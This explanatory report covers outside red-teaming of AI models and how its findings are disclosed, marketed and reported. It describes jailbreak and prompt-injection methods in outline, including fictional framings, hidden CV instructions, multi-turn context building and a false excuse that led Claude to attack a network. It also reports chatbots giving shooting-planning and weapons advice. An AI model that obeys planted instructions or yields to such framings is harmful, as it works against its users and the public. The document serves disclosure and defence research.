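# How outside findings about AI flaws are amplified, distorted or ignored

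## What is a third-party red-team finding, and what path does it take?

A third-party finding is a flaw in an AI system discovered by someone who does not work for its developer. Developers test their models before release, and academics, hobbyists, government institutes and security vendors continue testing them afterwards. Some findings reach the developer and lead to a change in the product. Others appear first on social media, and many never reach anybody who could act on them.

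Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call testing first-party if the developer does it in-house, second-party if it is done under contract, and third-party if there is no contract. They allow for grey areas, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, probably falls into one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described how his team at the institute attacks systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and then works with both companies on fixes.

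Most such findings come from red teaming, which is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think that red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, including its assumptions, and that AI testers now use it more narrowly, mostly to look for bad outputs from a finished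 model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, suppose a homework helper is meant to give hints but never answers. Without hacking into the system, a pupil gets the answers by asking for a scene in which a teacher reads out the answer key.

If the same scene also works for history, French and whatever else the pupil asks, the pupil has a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers these the most likely to enable real-world harm. This is because a dangerous project takes many questions and, as Davies explained, a universal jailbreak is a recipe that someone can reuse, unlike a trick that once made a model say something toxic.

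In a prompt injection the victim is usually the user. The attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read, and the model follows them against the user's interest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls this indirect prompt injection and also recognises a direct form, in which the attacker types the malicious instructions into the chat box. The direct form overlaps with jailbreaking, and people use the terms loosely.

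### Flaws and vulnerabilities

In software security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by leaking secrets, changing data or stopping the service. Many complaints about AI models do not fit this definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. A biased hiring model, for example, has a flaw even if nobody attacks it.

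It is unclear whether the homework helper has a vulnerability. No secret leaked, since anybody could work out the answers, and the service kept running. Its integrity arguably suffered, because it did something its developer had ruled out, but by that standard nearly every flaw in a model is a vulnerability and the word no longer distinguishes some flaws from others. The CV case is more clearly a vulnerability, because an outsider has altered a result on which the employer relies. Specialists also disagree on the vocabulary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source form for reporting AI flaws, defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and separates them only by the profession that tends to use each.

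One company has already relied on the distinction between flaws and vulnerabilities in answering a report. In spring 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and companies, told several developers about two jailbreaks that worked on their chatbots. The Chinese developer DeepSeek replied that its model had made up the supposedly secret text in the reporter's example, so nothing had leaked. It called this a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) accordingly has an entry marking DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but the text above that entry lists DeepSeek among the services on which the jailbreak works. Both statements can be true only if the entry is about vulnerabilities and the text above it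 is about flaws.

How a finding is labelled also affects the money and attention it receives. Longpre and Appel observe that developers who include AI systems in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports, often limit those bounties to security problems.

### The practice that people want to copy

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products have had decades to develop conventions for reporting them. CERT/CC has coordinated between the two since 1988, according to its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), started in 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, but its rules fit AI models awkwardly. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates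 severity from 0 to 10, while comparable scales for jailbreaks are still drafts. Bug bounties pay researchers for their findings. A safe harbour gives them some legal protection through a promise not to sue or ban those who test in good faith and within stated rules. US security agencies now recommend that companies offer safe harbour, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

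Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that outside disclosure improved security across several industries and led companies to release patches much faster.

### What changes when the product is a model

An ordinary software bug usually either works or does not, but a model's behaviour varies from try to try. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of prompts or attempts on which an attack works. This rate depends heavily on how they count. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is a little under 7%. A developer could therefore publish 7% and a tester 50% for the same weakness.

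People also expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is almost worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for new training data, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs, though, are unacceptable even once. Someone has to judge where in that range a report falls, and a company can reject a valid report by saying that the system is within its normal error rate, a claim outsiders cannot check.

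No one can point to a faulty line of code behind an AI flaw, so the remedy may be retraining, a change of architecture, or a narrower statement of what the product is for. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

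The same flaw can affect several companies' products. CERT/CC listed eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as vulnerable to the first of its two jailbreaks, which used almost identical wording on each. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute points out that a person who finds a problem in one system is not checking all the other vendors for it.

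### Safety classifiers and false positives

Developers cannot fix a model's flaw by patching a line of code, so they often add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. The United Nations University describes the earlier version of Anthropic's system as two such classifiers, one that checks incoming prompts and one that checks the model's answers in isolation. In Anthropic's automated tests, advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place.

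The filter's drawback is false positives, harmless requests that it blocks. Sources quote the same figure for this system, 0.38%, but mean different things by it. Anthropic presents it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which it did not find statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which introduces the successor system, gives it as the refusal rate on production traffic. The United Nations University restates it as roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries wrongly flagged.

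On the last reading, a rate as small as 0.38% can still mean that the filter blocks far more innocent questions than attacks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of every million queries are real attacks and that the filter stops 96 of them. It also blocks about 3,800 innocent questions, or about 40 for each attack it stops. A developer can nearly always answer a new jailbreak by making the filter stricter, but it will then block more innocent questions from ordinary users.

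The amount of computing required also matters. Anthropic reported that the earlier classifiers added 23.7% to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor that runs a lightweight screen over all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

### One report, from discovery to public record

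CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a software vulnerability report into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. An AI finding goes through much the same stages but can go wrong at more points.

Suppose Marek, a pharmacist who tests chatbots in his spare time, finds a fictional framing that gets one company's assistant to give advice on misusing medicines, which it normally refuses. He tries the framing twenty times on a Sunday through the free website, and it works fourteen times. It also works on a rival's assistant.

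**Discovery.** Marek decides what to look for and what counts as success. In an organised exercise, whoever writes the instructions makes part of that decision for the testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, keeping everything else about the attacker constant. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successes than those in between. Success rates were higher when instructions included worked examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. The attackers were AI systems, so the size of the effect on human testers is uncertain. Still, Feffer and colleagues have a point when they call results "uninterpretable" without their instructions, and instructions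 are easily lost, as are records of failed attacks.

**Report.** Marek chooses the recipient, and the fields on the recipient's form limit what he can report. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, one form had 53 fields and another had 7. Developers told them that a useful report includes the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but on most forms reporters either give only the model's name or add the rest as free text. If Marek writes that "the chatbot gave me drug advice", his report omits the website, the date and the rate of fourteen out of twenty. Longpre and Appel want reports about bad outputs to state how often those outputs appear.

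During triage, staff at the company decide whether the report is valid and how urgent it is. An employee who tries Marek's framing once has a 30% chance of seeing it fail and, if it does, may close the report as impossible to reproduce. A valid finding can also be sent to a programme that doesn't cover it. Google, for instance, distinguishes four categories of prompt attack and accepts three in its vulnerability programme, directing reports of content violations elsewhere.

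**Fix or refusal.** The developer alone decides what to do about the flaw. It can retrain the model, tighten a classifier, do nothing because a fix would cause too many false positives, or in an extreme case take the model offline, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they are using and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair, so Marek may never be able to prove that he was right. The rival company may hear nothing, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

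**Publication.** In CERT/CC's scheme, the finder, the company and the coordinator can each publish. Marek will sensibly leave out the exact wording of his attack to protect the public, but this also stops readers from checking his finding. His post may seem to contradict the company's safety documents even if both are accurate, because a model can resist jailbreaks better on some topics than on others. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

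**News coverage.** Reporters and editors decide whether there is a story, usually working from the advisory rather than the twenty attempts. The Hacker News (2025) opened its article on the CERT/CC jailbreaks by saying that various services were "vulnerable" to attacks that could produce "illicit or dangerous content". CERT/CC had said this too, but it had also described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", adding that their spread across so many systems raised the risk. Someone who reads only the article's opening sentence would not learn of that severity rating.

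Whoever maintains the public database decides what stays on file, but can file only what companies supply. CERT/CC notified most of the developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. In the note, CERT/CC credits "various affected vendors" with sending statements and changing their services. The note also has entries for seven companies. DeepSeek's contains a reply, and the other six are marked "Unknown", with a line saying CERT/CC has received no statement. Readers can't tell from the note which companies changed what.

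## Who looks for flaws, and what do they gain by publishing them?

Marek, the pharmacist who tests chatbots on Sundays, earns nothing from his finding and loses little if it turns out to be wrong. Most people whose findings reach the press have an employer, a funder or customers to think about, which affects what they test, when they publish and how strongly they word the result.

### Academics, non-profits and government institutes

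Academics live on salaries and grants. A serious mistake can lead to a retraction and lose them the trust of the colleagues who will review their next paper. They write mainly for other researchers, who tend to value a new attack over a careful repeat of an old one, so they have good reason to look for attacks that are new and work on many models. Italian researchers, for example, got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by phrasing their requests as poetry, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

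Some academics also run companies. The same article quotes Matt Fredrikson, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief executive of Gray Swan AI, a startup that helps companies secure their AI systems. Fredrikson said that determined people can get past safeguards, sometimes without much effort, a claim that is probably true and also good for Gray Swan's business.

Non-profits depend on foundations and donors, and they write for legislators, journalists and the public. An alarming result helps a campaign, but a wrong one damages the group's credibility with the officials it wants to persuade. Government institutes are publicly funded and answer to ministers. They may also need the developers' cooperation, as Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute does when it works with OpenAI and Anthropic on fixes. Any bias they have seems more likely to be towards mild wording than alarm,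 since they could lose access after a public quarrel.

### Bounty hunters and hobbyists

A bounty hunter earns money only when a company accepts a report, so the main audience is the staff who judge it. The company pays nothing for a wrong report or for a correct report of a flaw that the bounty excludes, so bounty hunters have little reason to look for excluded flaws.

Platforms that run bounties have a commercial interest in outside testing. HackerOne, one of the largest, helped write a paper that calls for more third-party evaluation of AI and better legal protection for researchers. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets support the paper's case partly by citing HackerOne's work for Anthropic and Snapchat. If developers follow the advice, some will presumably hire HackerOne. The argument that in-house testers miss things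 may still be correct, but HackerOne would have reason to make it even if it were wrong.

Hobbyists usually work unpaid for an audience of other enthusiasts, and they can gain status by being first. Some gain more by keeping quiet. The Star's article mentions people who hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before developers close the loophole. The more reliable a jailbreak is, the more someone who wants an unrestricted model loses by publishing it, so the public record is probably missing some of the best ones.

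### Rivals and business partners

Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and sells access to its models, also tests them. On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Microsoft announced that its red team had found the model to have "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model", according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). A business partner makes money if the model sells, so its praise is weak evidence, while its criticism deserves more attention than usual. The motives behind a partner's criticism can still be hard to judge. Amazon, for example, was an investor in Anthropic and also the source of the report that led to Claude Fable 5 being taken offline.

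A rival gains from the developer's embarrassment, but publishing a flaw is risky because the rival's own model may have it too. One of the two jailbreaks that CERT/CC publicised in 2025 worked on eight competing services.

Developers can also buy a company that tests AI models. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, a startup whose software finds security problems in AI models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Under OpenAI's ownership, anything Promptfoo publishes about GPT, Claude or Gemini comes from a company that develops the first and competes with the other two.

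### How security vendors make money

Many security vendors sell both the test that finds a flaw and the product that protects against it. F5, a network security company, agreed to buy one such vendor, CalypsoAI, in September 2025. According to F5, CalypsoAI's software tests customers' systems against more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month and gives them a risk score, and its guardrails block attacks while the systems are running. Publishing a flaw in a famous model helps sell both products because it worries potential customers and shows them the vendor is skilled.

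Larger security companies have been buying these firms quickly. Security Buzz's *Zscaler’s SPLX Acquisition Marks the Next Phase in AI Lifecycle Security* lists five deals, including Zscaler's purchase of SPLX, Check Point's of Lakera and Tenable's of Apex Security. CrowdStrike added two more firms in November 2026, according to Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026). Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack methods against customers' models. Otto's *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (2026) describes another purchase a month later. For each deal below, the buyer either stated a price or declined to give one.

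| Buyer | Firm bought | Date | Price stated by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | $212.1 million in cash, plus $10.6 million in replacement awards for staff |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Not disclosed |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | November 2026 | Not disclosed |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | November 2026 | Not disclosed |
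| F5 | Zenity | December 2026 | About $700 million |

Analysts' figures can differ from these. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* puts the Pangea deal at $260 million, while the amounts in CrowdStrike's filing add up to about $223 million. The filing leaves out awards that pay Pangea's staff for work after the sale, which may explain the difference.

In the same filing, CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million and recorded $210.2 million as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to Pangea's workforce, planned growth in new markets and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. A firm whose value lies mostly in its people and prospects has an obvious reason to show in public what those people can do.

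### The week GPT-5 came out

SPLX and NeuralTrust, two AI security firms, published attacks on GPT-5 the day after its release. Tenable, a larger security company, followed on 11 August and said its own attack had succeeded within 24 hours of the launch. All three used their posts to promote something they sell. SPLX offered a free red-team scan, NeuralTrust offered a demo, and Tenable (2025) advertised a product called AI Exposure.

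SPLX made the most quotable claim, that GPT-5's raw model was "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". For *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), the firm ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model in three configurations. These differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before any user types anything. The model's overall score was 11 with no system prompt, 57 with a basic safety prompt and 55 with a prompt "hardened" by SPLX's own product, where higher scores are better.

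The "nearly unusable" claim is about the configuration that scored 11, and a business would rarely deploy a model that way. Part of that test was also nearly impossible to pass. SPLX's "business alignment" category includes refusing tasks outside the company's field and not promoting its competitors, but a model without instructions has no information about the field or the competitors. GPT-5 scored 1.74 here, and GPT-4o, the older model that SPLX called the more robust of the two, scored 0.

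SPLX's figures also only partly support its claim that its hardening "brings GPT-5 to enterprise-grade safety levels". With the hardened prompt instead of the basic one, the security score rose from 43 to 55 and business alignment from 43 to 67, but safety fell from 57 to 52 and the overall score fell by two points. Some customers might want that trade, but they could reasonably question whether it is worth paying for.

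The comparison between models is more informative. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 81 overall against GPT-5's 57, and with the hardened prompt it scored 97 against 55. This is evidence that GPT-5 resisted SPLX's attacks less well than GPT-4o, although a hardening product developed on older models might favour them. It is also at odds with Microsoft's praise. When CyberScoop asked about SPLX, OpenAI named an academic jailbreak benchmark on which it had tested GPT-5. Its published safety documentation mentions more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers, which is evidence of effort but not of how GPT-5 compares with GPT-4o.

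NeuralTrust's evidence was much thinner. In *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, Jordà (2025) tried only to obtain instructions for a Molotov cocktail and recorded one "successful instance". Jordà fairly described the results as qualitative, since they show that the attack can work but not how often. Tenable obtained the same kind of instructions in four questions but did not state how many conversations it had tried. According to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*, the Molotov cocktail is a common way to prove a jailbreak. But the information is easy to find elsewhere, so obtaining it is weak evidence that the model would help with something rarer and more dangerous.

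These posts spread widely. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists NeuralTrust's one success as *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). A United Nations University article repeated SPLX's scores but apparently reversed one, saying that GPT-5 failed 43% of the business alignment tests when 43 was the model's score. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) was more careful, reporting that both firms were vendors and that the "raw" model had no system prompt.

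"Echo Chamber" is NeuralTrust's name for a technique that builds up a misleading context over several turns of conversation. The Star's article calls such names grandiose and gives Crescendo and Deceptive Delight as other examples. Names help researchers and defenders identify which technique they mean, but they also work as brands. A reporter who writes about Echo Chamber is likely to mention NeuralTrust, and a months-old attack can sound like a new discovery when somebody tries it on a new model.

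That makes a product launch a good time to publish. NeuralTrust had introduced Echo Chamber in June and used it in a jailbreak of Grok-4 two days after that model's release, and Jordà's GPT-5 post follows the structure of the Grok-4 one. With the technique and the outline ready, the firm only had to run the attack on whichever model reporters were writing about that week. The timing also has a better justification, because a business deciding whether to switch to GPT-5 needs to know its weaknesses before it switches. A quick test can help with that, if the vendor makes clear how little it has tested.

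### Mindgard's ten out of ten

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, reported that eight of ten chatbots had given advice on planning school shootings. The other two were Claude and Snapchat's chatbot. In May Mindgard, a company that sells automated red teaming to businesses, announced that it had broken the safeguards of both. Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning* (2026) says that its research raises the count to ten.

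Mindgard tested only two of the ten, however, and used a different method. By its own account, CNN's investigation had not captured what happens "under different adversarial conditions", and Mindgard's researcher, an experienced jailbreaker, created those conditions through sustained manipulation. The total of ten therefore combines eight that failed CNN's test with two that failed Mindgard's.

Mindgard's findings are still serious. The researcher published censored screenshots in which both chatbots give advice that their developers' rules forbid, and Claude's answer was detailed enough to need heavy censoring. Snapchat's chatbot needed only one or two prompts, although the answers it gave this way were less detailed and the researcher concedes having asked for the content. This easier route is arguably the most worrying part of the post, because it takes much less skill. Mindgard doesn't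 say how many attempts either chatbot took, except that Claude needed "only a few rerolls", meaning regenerated answers. It also names two versions of Claude but doesn't make clear which wrote the plan. Readers can conclude that each chatbot failed at least once, but they can't tell how often an ordinary user would see the same thing.

Mindgard gained a good deal by linking its work to CNN's story. It reached people who would never read a vendor's blog, and it appeared to have succeeded where a large news organisation had failed. It found its Claude jailbreak on 7 February, before CNN published, but did not write to Anthropic until 17 April. It published on 6 May, a week after first contacting Snap, the company behind Snapchat. By then Snap had closed the report, and Anthropic had sent only what looked like an automated reply about an account ban.

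### Which findings vendors choose to publish

Security companies were using research as marketing long before chatbots. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined how this affects what the public learns about hacking, using 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Commercial firms published 629 of the reports, and independent research centres published 71. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and only 22 made those attacks their main subject.

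Their explanation is that customers can't easily compare security firms, so a firm proves its skill by taking apart a dramatic attack on an important victim. Publishing the analysis as a free report attracts buyers for the firm's paid reports and protection services, which charities can rarely afford. Firms are therefore more likely to report a threat if the technique is new, the victim is prominent or the attacker is notorious. The coverage of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, fits this account. Only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, although one security firm's investigation of a 2016 campaign had found that 36% of the targets were in civil society.

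Maschmeyer and colleagues accuse the firms of omission rather than fabrication. They acknowledge that their data can't prove that commercial motives caused the pattern, and that independent centres are biased towards civil society. Deibert, a co-author, directs one of those centres, Citizen Lab, so the comparison is not entirely disinterested. But the low share of commercial reports on civil society is a simple count, and it is hard to see how the researchers' loyalties could have produced it.

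Much of this probably carries over to AI. Customers have just as much trouble judging an AI security firm, and the posts about GPT-5 also present a threat and then a product. In AI, the three selection criteria would roughly become a named technique, a famous model and a frightening output. If so, vendors will tend to neglect flaws in obscure models, failures in less widely spoken languages and undramatic harms such as a biased hiring tool, particularly where the people affected don't buy security products. This is a prediction from a neighbouring field, though, and somebody would have to count AI reports the same way to confirm it.

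A red-teaming vendor has more room to be selective than the firms in the older study, because it chooses the target, the attack and the harm, whereas those firms were reporting on real attackers and real victims. But anybody with an account can test a public chatbot, while evidence of a real intrusion is often inside a customer's network. Academics and hobbyists can therefore look where the vendors don't and try to repeat what the vendors report.

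### The case for vendors

Without vendors there would be much less testing. Maschmeyer and colleagues point out that independent centres have only a fraction of commercial firms' resources, and that these centres produced about a tenth of the reports in their collection. The researchers regard the free commercial reports as a public good because defenders and scholars can use them whatever the vendors' motives. The same seems true in AI. According to Otto, Zenity's research arm has more than 30 threat researchers and co-leads a widely used list of the main security risks in AI agents. Few universities or charities could pay for a team of that size.

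Security vendors also find serious flaws. In April 2026, researchers at the security firm LayerX found that they could get Claude to attack a computer network by giving it a false but plausible excuse. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later when the New York Times wrote about it. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences, so Anthropic's inaction does not show that the finding was wrong or trivial.

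Vendors also risk losing sales if they invent results, because their customers employ security staff who can rerun a published attack. This risk deters false claims well, but exaggerated ones much less. Every number in SPLX's table may be correct, and a customer who repeated the tests could then object only to the words "nearly unusable". Zscaler bought SPLX about three months after the post, so the wording does not seem to have done SPLX much harm.

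## Where can an outsider report a flaw, and who else learns of it?

Marek's fictional framing worked on two companies' assistants, so he has two reports to send. Each company decides which reports it will take. Some companies also require a confidentiality agreement. If he signs one, the other company and the public may never hear of the flaw.

### What AI companies agree to accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 AI companies. Many firms call themselves AI companies with little basis, so the researchers chose companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI categories. The sample includes OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but also Zoom, Tripadvisor and many makers of data-science software.

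For each company, the researchers searched bug bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites list their security contacts. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Some of these may have a channel that the researchers missed, but an outsider would probably miss it too. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% had no channel.

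Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and a few of those policies ruled them out. The first was Tripadvisor, which excluded its AI product from its bounty program in December 2018. Piao and colleagues counted how often the 48 policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
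| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's private model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or let someone copy the model. They are much less willing to accept reports that a user got the model to give forbidden answers.

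The counts are small, though. If one more company had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the acceptance rate would have been 36% rather than 27%. The three acceptances also come from a sample of 264 companies, most of which don't mention jailbreaks. A company may still fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them, as Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did with at least one prompt injection. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd also let reporters label a flaw as AI-related when the company's policy doesn't mention AI flaws, but the reporter can't know in advance whether the company will accept the report.

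Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws mostly pay what they would for any other bug. Of the 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used their ordinary price list, nine paid more than for most comparable bugs, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 real incidents involving companies in their sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content.

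The two figures are hard to compare. The 5% is a share of all 264 companies, most of which mention no AI flaws at all. It is about 13 companies, or over a quarter of the 48 that do mention them. The database also favours incidents that make news, as the researchers acknowledge, and a chatbot's racist reply makes news more easily than a data leak that a company quietly fixes. Even so, someone who finds one of the most commonly reported kinds of failure will usually have no formal programme to send it to.

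The researchers read companies' policies but did not track what happened to any reports, so they could not tell whether companies with generous policies act on what they receive. They also couldn't see the rules of private bounties. Their data end in August 2025, and several developers have changed their programmes since then.

### Where a jailbreak can go in 2026

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no programme. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

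Google directs people to feedback options inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but cannot describe the method that produced it. A report of a universal jailbreak needs to describe the method, because blocking one answer leaves all the others available. SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models.

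OpenAI and Anthropic each offer more than one route, with very different terms.

| Route | Who can use it | Payment | What the finder can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological-risk bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nothing |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants | Yes | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
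| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic's email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | None promised | Unclear |

OpenAI's own pages confirm what Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about its bounty. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, required applicants to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", the same wording as in OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5. OpenAI later doubled the 2026 reward to $50,000 and limited the program to GPT-5.6 after 27 July. The program takes applications on a rolling basis, whereas the 2025 bounty accepted them for only three weeks.

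Anthropic first used its bounty to test its classifiers before releasing them publicly. The bounty's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent.

Marek's finding fits neither bounty, because it concerns advice on misusing medicines, not biological weapons. If one of his two assistants is Claude, he can still email Anthropic. In its public bug bounty policy of May 2026, the company puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them by email with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounties "has nowhere to safely disclose" a jailbreak on weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic offers no payment for emailed jailbreaks, and it is unclear whether its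 promise to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days covers them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also gives a different email address for the same kind of report, so Marek may not know which one to use.

The cyber programme is much more open. Anthropic announced it in July 2026, when the company put Claude Fable 5 back into service after the US government's intervention. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

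Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of the outside pressure over Fable 5, not because the risk is smaller. The timing supports this view, but there is also a reason to treat the two kinds differently. Anthropic's announcement repeats the security community's long-held view that publishing software vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders learn what to repair. A hospital can patch its computers after a warning, but protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer. This justifies more caution about biological jailbreaks, though perhaps not a ban on ever mentioning them.

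### How long a jailbreak should stay secret

Secrecy is easiest to defend before the developer blocks a jailbreak, because anyone who reads about it on social media can use it, and some of those readers may be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose the current NDAs but accept this argument, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

A developer can also reasonably argue for keeping a flaw secret after fixing it. A software patch normally closes a specific hole, but a reworded version of a blocked jailbreak may get through, and the original may still work on a competitor's model. An embargo that ends on the day of the fix could therefore end too early.

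That is a good reason to withhold the exact prompt for a long time, but a much weaker reason to hide that the jailbreak existed. Under the two bounties' terms, participants need the developer's permission to tell the public how serious a flaw was or how long the developer took to fix it. Without that permission, governments and customers have to rely on what the company chooses to publish. It is also unclear whether participants can warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. If they can't, the agreement leaves that developer's users exposed in order to protect the first company's secret.

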